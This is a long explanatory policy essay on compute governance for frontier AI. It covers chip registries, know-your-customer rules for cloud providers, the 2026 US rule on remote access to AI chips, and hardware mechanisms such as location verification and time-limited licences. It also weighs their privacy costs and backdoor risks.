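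The plan depends on finding the chips that already exist. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could locate 98.5 per cent of them, mostly by spotting large datacentres, which are conspicuous, and otherwise by following sales records. On the world total implied by Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 180,000 to 255,000 H100-equivalents, enough for several runs of 10^26 FLOP at once if one owner held them all. The AI Futures Project calculates that a government which hid that share would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The reassurance therefore depends on secret development being slow as well as on few chips being missing, and both estimates are untested forecasts.

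Most of these records are about companies and quantities. The exception is the proof that a datacentre is running the declared code, which could expose private work unless the technology can confirm the code without revealing it. Plan A allows limits on ordinary consumer hardware if production grows enough, and it calls for AI providers not to store consumers' conversations.

### The comparison with controlled medicines

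Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, defended these rules in July 2026 against critics who called them a global panopticon. Some of his own writing went into Plan A, so he is not a neutral judge. He argues that regulation can do harm directly, by making something scarcer or more expensive, or indirectly, through enforcement. The American ban on cocaine led to police raids without warning and to drug cartels. His main comparison is with the rules on controlled medicines, where he sees no similar effects and a month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14. There are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and they belong to bigger companies, so he expects them to be easier to regulate.

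He estimates that Plan A would move chipmaking from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for burdensome regulation. He based this guess on three others. His own was a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, while the guesses from a chip expert and an AI model both ended at or above the 95th.

Alexander admits that the medicine rules are "extremely burdensome" for doctors and patients. Doctors fill in more forms and argue with pharmacists, and patients sometimes miss prescriptions or face severe shortages. This weakens his comparison because it shows that rules aimed at companies can make life worse for individuals even if nobody spies on them. The equivalent for computing would be a university that waits months for chips, or a small firm that cannot get permission to buy second-hand ones.

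Chip rules could protect privacy better than the medicine rules, because a chip register can end at the datacentre and needs no equivalent of the pharmacies' database. Enforcement should also be less intrusive, because a single AI chip is no use for training a leading model. A single pill is useful to the person who takes it, so there is an illegal market with many small buyers, and the police have reasons to search homes and cars. Chip enforcement would lose this advantage if a few chips became enough to build something dangerous.

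Scher and colleagues offer closer parallels for the inspections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat companies cannot slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. These inspectors do not record who uses the electricity or eats the meat.

Under Plan A, either the United States or China could halt a datacentre in the other's territory, and everybody who relied on it would lose the service, even if neither government had recorded anything about them. None of the precedents above includes an off switch like this. A drug regulator can close a factory, but neither it nor a foreign government can make the pills in people's cupboards stop working.

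## Cloud providers and know-your-customer rules

Chip registries and factory inspections track AI chips from one owner to the next. A chip passes through only a few companies, most of them large, between the factory and the company that installs it. Once the owner rents it out, anyone could be using it. Few people own an H100, but a customer could rent 32 of them for an hour for about $180, at $5.60 per chip. A list of chip owners would also leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute.

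Renting out chips makes oversight easier in one respect, because a cloud company keeps the chips and can end a customer's access at any time. But the company has to know which customers to refuse. *Know-your-customer (KYC) rules* require a seller to identify its customers and report some of them, as banks already must.

### Proposals for checks on cloud customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government extend know-your-customer rules to companies that rent out computing. The government would set a compute threshold high enough to affect only developers of the most advanced models, and would adjust it over time. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would need staff able to design the rules with industry and enforce them. It would also need other countries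 to cooperate, since a customer refused in one country could otherwise rent in another. Egan and Heim concede that the scheme would not address every AI risk, but they consider it more precise and flexible than the alternatives.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and others, develops the idea by giving providers four roles. They would protect AI models and equipment from theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce the rules by refusing or cutting off customers who break them. Verification would cover a customer's identity, the type of job it is running, and how much compute it has used.

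Customer checks do not work on a developer that owns its chips. Google, for example, rents out computing and trains its own models on the same kind of hardware. It would be checking itself, so a government would have to regulate such companies directly.

The United States nearly adopted a version of these ideas. Besides imposing reporting duties on developers, President Biden's 2023 executive order called for cloud companies to follow know-your-customer procedures, partly to find out whether foreign entities were training AI in American datacentres (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies renting out computing, or "infrastructure as a service", to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

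The reporting duty was narrow, but the identity checks had no minimum rental size and would have covered even a student abroad renting the smallest server. Providers would have had to ask every customer to find out which ones were foreign. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order. The identity checks could have survived the revocation because they also rested on an order about cyberattacks that Trump had signed in 2021, but there is no sign that Commerce later finalized them.

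### What a provider can see

A provider learns a good deal before any computing starts. To open an account, a customer gives a name, contact details and a means of payment. These may belong to a shell company, so a serious check also covers who owns the customer. The order then specifies the type and number of chips and the rental period.

A cloud provider can use its billing records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days, at a maximum of 10^15 operations per second per chip, can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. In practice the customer would probably manage about 10^24, far too little to train a 10^26 FLOP model.

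While the job runs, the provider can also measure electricity use and network traffic. The chips in a training run compute each step together and exchange results before starting the next, so they send one another large amounts of data and their power use tends to rise and fall in unison. Chips running inference handle separate user requests, so their load varies with demand over the day. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to tell whether a job is large-scale training or inference and how much compute it has used.

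That conclusion is about technical feasibility and is most convincing for customers who are not trying to hide anything. A dishonest customer could send itself fake requests to make a training cluster look like a busy chatbot, although the chips used for this would not be available for training. Honest work can be ambiguous too. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions and the developer then adjusts it according to how well it did, so one job includes both inference and training. A provider that sees a suspicious pattern therefore has good reason to ask the customer for an explanation, but the pattern is poor evidence for a penalty.

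Signals such as billing records and power use do not reveal the code, the training data, the purpose of the model or what it can do. A provider would have to open the customer's files or memory to find out. Some could do so, particularly if they run the training software on the customer's behalf. Others rent out bare machines, and some recent AI chips can encrypt a customer's work so that the operator cannot read it. Chips that report on their own use might provide some of this information without exposing the customer's work.

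### American rules on remote access

The customer checks that American law now requires came out of rivalry with China. Since October 2023 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they take delivery. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, so Chinese companies could still rent the restricted chips abroad. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in January 2025, in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that TikTok's owner ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of datacentre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

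BIS first approached the problem indirectly. In guidance issued in May 2025 (summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*), it told sellers to treat it as a warning sign if a datacentre trained models for Chinese companies, because the models might serve weapons or military intelligence. In January 2026 Commerce began to consider licences for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China itself, on conditions including that buyers screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. These conditions have had little testing in practice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, but none had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments.

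The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would give BIS explicit power to license remote access to controlled chips and to punish violations (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate had not passed it by early December.

Commerce went ahead without it on 16 November, when BIS released an interim rule on remote access. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Anyone exporting advanced AI chips to a datacentre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know the datacentre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. Being aware that this is highly probable counts as knowing.

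The rule measures computing in *total processing performance* (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. The limit is 12 million, or 758 H100s according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). By the arithmetic used for the 10^26 example, that many chips could perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They would draw only about one megawatt, too little for satellites to help find them.

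WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS adds up all covered companies' access at one datacentre, or across datacentres that share work as a unit. Ten Chinese customers with 76 H100s each would therefore together exceed the limit. The rule also applies to a customer from an unlisted country that trains or supplies models for a company in a listed one.

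BIS expects exporters selling to a datacentre to obtain its KYC records, including who directly or indirectly owns each of its customers. If the datacentre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation unless the exporter resolves the doubt. Datacentres that already provide a "significant" amount of computing to the covered companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule does not define "significant", though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP.

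Commerce's curbs on shipments to Southeast Asia date from 17 November, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. They appear to be part of the same rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS each month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these monthly reports list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, and the type, quantity and computing power of the chips. Suppliers don't have to report how the chips are used.

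Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows why Commerce wants sellers to check more than who signs the order. The company recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to the China controls, including dealings with an Alibaba subsidiary, according to *Nvidia CFO says 'everything is intact' as CEO Huang denies sharing secrets* (2026). American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the company has denied wrongdoing. Commerce put it and six other companies on its trade blacklist on 23 November.

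The new rule may not survive in its present form. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. WilmerHale doubts that existing law authorises all of the rule, because BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that the 2023 controls already applied where a Chinese company was the main user of a datacentre, which would make some past rentals violations.

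Congress could settle the question. Nvidia supports a law to authorise the remote-access rules and is already applying them worldwide, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that three chip bills had cleared the last political obstacle to joining the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. One of them, the revised AI Overwatch Act, would permanently ban Chinese companies from using the most advanced chips remotely. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three, and it will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass it.

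As a defence against rogue AI, the rule has large gaps. It sorts customers by the nationality of their owners, so a group from any country it doesn't cover can rent 50,000 chips without triggering it. It also leaves out datacentres in the United States, because chips installed there were never exported. The unfinished 2024 proposal would at least have required providers to identify foreign customers inside the United States. The 2026 rule does establish that a government can make sellers of hardware responsible for knowing who rents it, including the owners behind a corporate name.

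### When oversight of compute becomes surveillance of customers

The same rule shows how a compute limit can lead to inspection of content. It exempts datacentres that provide computing only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, but not systems that generate text, images or code. Power readings cannot reliably distinguish a shop's ranking model from other AI work, so enforcing the exemption requires either taking the customer's word or looking at what the customer is running. A rule based only on the quantity of computing would avoid this problem.

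Size thresholds matter even more, because they determine how many customers providers must keep files on. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, or 8,000 chips running for a year. Renting that much would cost $390 million at $5.60 per H100-hour, and at least $100 million even at lower rates. The world's 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents could supply at most about 2,100 customers of that size for a year. The true number is far smaller, since five developers use up to half of that capacity and some of them own their chips. Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP, so a rule covering only training would affect perhaps 10 or 20 renters. A rule that counted all computing would affect a few dozen, all of them companies or governments.

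A 10^23 rule is a thousand times stricter. It would cover anyone who used the equivalent of eight H100s for a year, which costs roughly $100,000 to $390,000. No public count of such customers exists. If smaller renters use 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, and the average one uses ten times the threshold, there would be about 8,000 to 11,000 of them, though either assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of three. They would include drug companies, start-ups and university departments, but still hardly any private individuals.

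Customers could avoid a threshold by dividing their orders among several providers. Developers already routinely save partly trained models as files, which they could load at another provider. Someone could train for nine days at each of ten companies, and each would see only a tenth of the run. A limit on cluster size would catch this if all ten clusters were large. To stay below that limit too, the customer would have to use smaller clusters for longer. With 4,000 H100s at a time, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost two years.

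Regulators can catch split orders only by pooling records from different providers. If each provider reported every customer who reached a tenth of the legal threshold, a customer would need more than ten providers to reach the threshold unreported. Few companies have thousands of advanced chips to spare, so this would work quite well for a 10^26 FLOP rule, and the pooled register would contain perhaps a few hundred organisations. Under a 10^23 FLOP rule, providers would have to report everyone above 10^22 FLOP, which costs between $10,000 and $39,000. By the same rough assumptions, that could mean 100,000 customers, including individual researchers and very small firms.

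The pooled register would also need to match customers who use different names, which means recording who owns each company and, at the lower threshold, checking personal identity documents. Officials would then hold a central list of people who do a lot of computing, most of them for ordinary reasons. The list would not record what they computed, but it would reveal far more than a chip register. Cloud checks are therefore much easier to defend on privacy grounds at 10^26 than at 10^23, and the need to prevent evasion makes the difference larger.

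How much the state learns also depends on who holds the customer records. If providers keep them and report only customers who cross a threshold, the state learns about a few large buyers, but if providers send everything, the state can search the records for other purposes. Under the American rule of November 2026, a datacentre's customer records go to the companies that supply its chips, which must be able to pass them to BIS. Malaysia is taking a less intrusive approach by requiring datacentres to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

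Cloud providers also have to keep records long enough to reveal a training run spread over many months, which argues for keeping them for a year or two. Keeping them longer mainly helps agencies that want them for other purposes. Bernabei and colleagues recall that in 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple give it access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court heard the dispute, so the legal question stayed open. A cloud company that holds years of customers' names, payments and working hours should expect similar demands, and its surest protection is to have already deleted the records of small customers.

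## Chips that show compliance without revealing the work

Cloud companies' records do not show where a resold chip has gone or what a dishonest customer is running, and fuller records would intrude on honest customers' privacy. Some researchers therefore propose getting the evidence from the chips themselves. A *hardware-enabled mechanism* is a function built into or attached to an AI chip that reports on or limits its use. Ideally, it would let an inspector confirm that a datacentre had followed a rule without learning anything else about the work.

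Mechanisms vary widely in how well they show compliance without revealing the work, and in how soon anyone could use them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys twenty ways of overseeing computing, from customer checks and site inspections to off switches, and rates each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The ratings are based on published work, not new tests. Most of the deployable tools are administrative, and those that rival states would most need to verify a treaty are the least mature.

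### Checking where a chip is

*Location verification* by signal delay works because no message travels faster than light. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. The signature shows which chip answered. Because the number is new each time, nobody can replay an old answer.

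Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If a chip's answer reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sent its query, the signal took an average of at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. For a server in Singapore, that rules out the Chinese mainland and Hainan island, which is almost 2,000 km away. Radio links carry signals at about 300 km a millisecond, so a cautious inspector would extend the limit to 1,500 km, which still rules out both places.

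A short delay shows that a chip is near the server, but a long one doesn't show that it is far away, because slow equipment and winding cable routes also add delay. Each measurement places the chip within a circle around a server, so using servers in several places narrows its location to the area where the circles overlap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

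With location verification, the server operator learns each chip's identity and rough position but nothing about its work. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study for the think tank IAPS, Brass and Aarne conclude that chips could support this in the near future through software alone. Ansari reports that they put the cost of a few dozen servers below $1 million over several years.

The main weakness is that someone could extract the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that anyone who did so could fake the chip's location. A computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline so that it never answers, but its failure to answer would give investigators a reason to ask the registered owner to produce it.

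In September 2026 CSET published a comparison of five ways to find exported chips: site inspections, mailing chips back for inspection, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, described the results to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Only site inspections and geolocation by signal timing met the requirements of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. Feldgoise still says signal timing has serious limitations, and he would send inspectors to follow up its leads.

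Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If they were all as fast as an H100 and were in one place, they could fill fourteen of the 32,000-chip clusters that a run of 10^26 FLOP requires. Nobody knows how concentrated they are, but a number this large counts against the claim that governments can already withhold this hardware.

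A chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks are still worth having, but this gap is a good reason to combine them with the customer checks described in the previous section.

### Licences that run out

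Time-limited licences extend control from the purchase of a chip to its continued use. Ansari describes a detailed design by the researcher Petrie, in which thousands of small security blocks across the chip each control some circuitry that the chip needs. Every block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, which the licensing authority signs. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in read-only memory and refills the allowance. If no valid licence arrives, the allowance reaches zero and the block introduces faults that make the chip useless.

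A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The research organisation RAND has proposed a gentler version that would slow a chip to 1 per cent of its speed when its licence expired. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which suggests the idea is commercially workable.

Suppose each licence covers 30 days of full use. A 90-day training run would need an initial licence and two renewals, and an authority could stop it after 60 days by refusing the second renewal. The authority would learn which chips the licence requests were for and how quickly the licences were used up, but not what the chips were computing. It could therefore limit the amount of computing but not enforce rules about its purpose.

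In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version of such controls. He compares the controls to the security features that let a phone accept only approved software and make it useless to a thief. Ansari, more cautious, cites an estimate that metering built into chips would take leading firms 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The two views are compatible if the first version only has to work on owners who aren't trying to break it. A state that wanted to cheat on a treaty would have physical possession of the chips and years to try to defeat the controls.

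### Proving what ran and how much

*Attestation* is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it runs. On the H100, it begins with a key that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature. It can then compute and sign a *hash* of what it has loaded. A hash is a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. An inspector who has the approved code can compute its hash and compare the two, but without the code, the inspector would learn almost nothing from the chip's hash.

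Attesting how much compute a run used is harder. The H100 already has counters that record arithmetic operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. They would be adequate for a regulator dealing with a cooperative company, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against an opponent.

A developer could instead prove how it trained the model. During training, it would save copies of the partly trained model at intervals, record the data used between them, and give the inspectors only the hashes of these files. The inspectors would later pick some intervals at random, and somebody would re-run them to see whether the result matched the next saved copy. The developer could not substitute a different history, because the new files would not match the hashes it had already handed over.

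Scher and Thiergart would use such checks for what they call compute accounting. An operator declares what its chips did, inspectors verify enough of the declaration, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. How much the inspectors must check depends heavily on the compute limit. A datacentre with 100,000 H100s, at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Hiding a run of 10^26 FLOP there would take 32 per cent of its capacity. If the inspectors divided the declared work into equal pieces and re-ran eight chosen at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false piece.

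Under the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, a hidden run would need only 0.3 per cent of the same capacity, and inspectors would have to re-run almost a thousand pieces for the same confidence. Both calculations assume that re-running a false piece always exposes it and that the operator has not spread the hidden run over other sites. A strict limit therefore takes much more work to verify and is more intrusive.

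### Keeping the work private during a check

Somebody has to see the code and data in order to re-run them, and a company or government would be reluctant to show them to a rival. Researchers have proposed several ways around this:

- *Confidential computing* runs a job in a sealed part of the chip, which researchers call a trusted execution environment, so that not even the datacentre's owner can read it. The seal can be combined with attestation, so that the inspector learns which code ran without learning what data went into it.
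- *Zero-knowledge proofs* are mathematical proofs that a statement is true which reveal nothing else. In principle a developer could prove that a run stayed below a limit while keeping the model, the code and the data secret.
- *A mutually trusted datacentre* would re-run samples inside a facility that both sides had checked, and only the result of the comparison would leave it.
- *Storage at the source* keeps the saved copies of the model with the developer, so that the inspectors hold only hashes until they choose a sample.

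Confidential computing is the closest to use, since cloud companies already sell it. Ansari reports that it did not yet work across many chips at once, which a large training run would require, but the paper is older and Nvidia had suggested adding such support in its next generation. Security is the bigger problem. Researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's version of the sealed environment, sometimes by physically interfering with the processor, and other versions can leak secrets through their timing or power use. If somebody broke the cryptography built into the hardware, the owner would have to replace the chips.

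Zero-knowledge proofs take far too much computing to cover a training run of this size, so some researchers prefer a mutually trusted datacentre. Scher and Thiergart say that would be hard to achieve, because each side has to believe that the other has not hidden anything in the building or the machines.

Inspectors could also avoid reading the code by classifying workloads from outside, as cloud providers can. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model in cooperative cloud settings. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. A tool that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 10,000 honest users' jobs would also produce 500 false alarms, and clearing each one might require inspectors to look at the code.

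Scher and Thiergart fall back on site inspections, which can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. The operator loses some secrecy, but users need not lose any as long as the inspectors look at machines and not at files.

### Slowing the links between chips

The mechanism that needs the least information, from MIRI's draft treaty, slows the connections between chips so that they can serve users but not train a large model. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips that can communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world.

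As a rough illustration, suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter model across many such groups, and each group must send two bytes per parameter after each step, or 2,000 gigabytes (GB). An earlier proposal, on which the US Commerce Department invited comment, would have limited chips to 1 GB a second outside an authorised group. If the whole group shared one link of that speed, each exchange would take 33 minutes, and communication alone would take about 230 days over 10,000 steps. If each of the 128 chips had its own 1 GB-a-second link, the exchange would take only about 16 seconds. The limit would therefore have to apply to the group as a whole, not to each chip.

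An inspector would only need to see the wiring and perhaps measure the traffic. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access to the site and only minor changes to existing technology. Ansari considers limits built into chips speculative and limits on a site's network near-term. Ansari also finds no published analysis of what speed limit would stop the largest training runs without obstructing legitimate scientific computing. New training methods that need less communication would also weaken the limit over time.

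### Processors that answer pass or fail

The most ambitious designs are called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG. An extra processor sits with the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and monitors the instructions and data that pass in and out. It checks them against a rule, such as a limit on training compute, and reports only whether the chip complied. Data leaves the enclosure encrypted. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its secrets or blows tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

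Such a processor could count operations without counting any twice, confirm which data a developer had used by comparing hashes, and show what the chips had not done by accounting for all their time. According to Scher and Thiergart, engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Its designers are confident that some variant will work, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and support only simple rules. They think strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published an estimate of how much routing everything through a second processor would slow a chip.

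How much a pass-or-fail answer reveals depends on the rule being checked. Answering "Did this run use less than 10^26 FLOP?" reveals almost nothing, but answering "Did the training data include this document?" reveals more. An inspector who could ask twenty such questions could in principle tell apart about a million possibilities, so the questions would have to be few, published in advance and hard to change.

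The table compares what leaves the chip or the site under each mechanism, and gives Ansari's ratings from April 2026.

| Mechanism | What it reveals | To whom | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Chip's identity and rough position | Whoever runs the servers | Near-term in software; strong protection against tampering needs research |
| Time-limited licences | Chip's identity and rate of use | Licensing authority | Needs research |
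| Attestation of code and compute | Hashes and totals | Inspector | Needs research, though commercial versions exist |
| Re-running samples | Code and data for the chosen samples | Sealed facility | Needs research |
| Limits on links | Wiring and speed of connections | Site inspector | Speculative on chips; near-term for a site's network |
| FlexHEG | Pass or fail | Whoever sets the rule | Needs research |

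### The backdoor objection

A chip that can report its location or stop on command has a function its owner does not control, which critics say makes it a target for attackers. Someone who stole the signing key for a licence system could threaten to withhold renewals from every datacentre that depended on it, and a flaw in the checking software would exist in millions of chips at once.

In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found monitoring tools for Nvidia chips that anyone on the internet could read without a password. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), the tools revealed the model and individual identifier of more than 12,000 chips belonging to nearly 300 organisations. Lava had also found a flaw that let an outsider crash the monitoring, which Nvidia has since fixed. The tool, DCGM Exporter, is for operators' own use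 and is unrelated to export controls, and it leaked equipment lists rather than anyone's work. Operators had left the service open, an ordinary mistake that they could also make with compulsory reporting tools.

The same discovery shows why signal timing is better than looking up internet addresses. Lava found 32 B300s, advanced chips that need an American licence for export to China, at addresses registered in China. But the firm warned that a relay could have made hardware elsewhere appear to be there.

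The objection also applies to the legitimate holder of the keys. A government could withhold licences from an ally during a trade dispute, and China's leading cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies this, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, and in 2025 it publicly rejected building kill switches into its chips. Suspicion of a backdoor could still be enough to make customers buy elsewhere, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. If they did not, buyers would have more reason to fund rival chipmakers, and the supply chain the whole approach depends on would become less concentrated.

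A third worry is that the mechanism could be put to other uses. If the manufacturer can change the rules by software update, a mechanism that a government introduces to cap training runs could later check for forbidden topics or slow down a disfavoured customer. This would require no new law or hardware, and the chips' owners might not notice.

Supporters reply that designers could publish the hardware and software so that anyone could look for hidden functions. Several proposals would use open designs for the security processor. This would offer real protection, though outsiders would also need to know that the chips in a datacentre match the published design. Inspectors could take some chips apart to check, but Ansari cites a study of AI auditing which concludes that the highest level of assurance, including destructive tests of sample hardware, is not yet feasible.

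Supporters also propose sharing the keys among several parties. If halting a chip takes the signatures of five governments, no single government can abuse that power, but if continuing to run takes all five signatures, any one of them can stop the chip by refusing to sign. A majority rule avoids the single veto but lets three governments shut out the other two. Ansari found no prototype of shared control over training runs, and no settled answer to what happens when one signatory fails to respond.

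The last reply is to fix the function in the hardware. A chip that could only sign a random number could prove its location but could never report on its owner's work, whatever a later government wanted. But nobody could repair a flaw in it or adapt its rule. Fixed designs are therefore more attractive for location checks, which are simple and unlikely to change, than for FlexHEG, whose advantage is that its rules can change. A wary owner would accept a flexible design only if each new rule needed the owner's consent or the agreement of rival key-holders, which would also slow corrections.

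Ansari argues that the hardware should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, but need not make it impossible. This standard suits a treaty, because a broken seal is grounds for an inspection. It is less useful against smugglers, who do not expect their chips to be inspected.

### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

American politicians have concentrated on location, the least intrusive of these functions. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who designed chips as a physicist, originally wanted more. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, he planned a bill in 2025 requiring regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced that May, covered tracking but did not provide for disabling diverted chips. Foster later co-sponsored the House version.

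The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the bill's main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Companies would also have to report when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of prohibited countries, or when they had evidence of tampering.

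The 2025 bill had allowed only 180 days for the first step. Stronger mechanisms would be optional and, on Rehman's reading, might arrive about four years after enactment. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the auditors came. Commerce could satisfy the requirement with audits and paperwork, so the Act might not add any new function to a chip.

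The industry disputes that tracking is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had been much less doubtful in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as saying that they reacted to technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

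The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia's more public admission that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". The group says that working prototypes already run on H100s. It also calls the trade associations' argument circular, since they want proof at global scale before any deployment. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Timing a signal is plainly feasible, and CSET's study supports that, but nobody has shown that the keys would survive well-funded attempts to extract them.

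Nvidia had meanwhile built much of what the bill asks for. In December 2025 it presented Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor chips across datacentres, and confirmed to Reuters that it could tell which country a chip was in. When MIT Technology Review asked about tracking in October 2026, Nvidia avoided the question and replied that diversion was insignificant, according to Infobae. On 30 November Nvidia announced that some AI cloud companies outside the United States must use the tool, so that the Commerce Department can audit where their chips are, but it gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News. A few weeks earlier Nvidia had said that tens of millions of its chips were in service in approved countries, so the tool probably covers less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's chips.

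Fleet Intelligence also reveals more than a location check requires. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, it collects power use, temperature, hardware status, system configuration and network delay, signs the data with the chip's built-in certificate and sends it to Nvidia. A signed reply and its delay would be enough to locate a chip. Power readings also give clues to what a cluster is doing, so Nvidia, a private supplier, would learn about its customers' business. It would not learn the content of the work or anything about individual users.

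The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on exported chips, Eastland reports. In early December, the fate of the Act and two other chip bills depended on the annual defence bill. The Senate's version had included all three by late November, and Beijing has repeatedly denounced them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Eastland reports that the bills changed little in the final negotiations.

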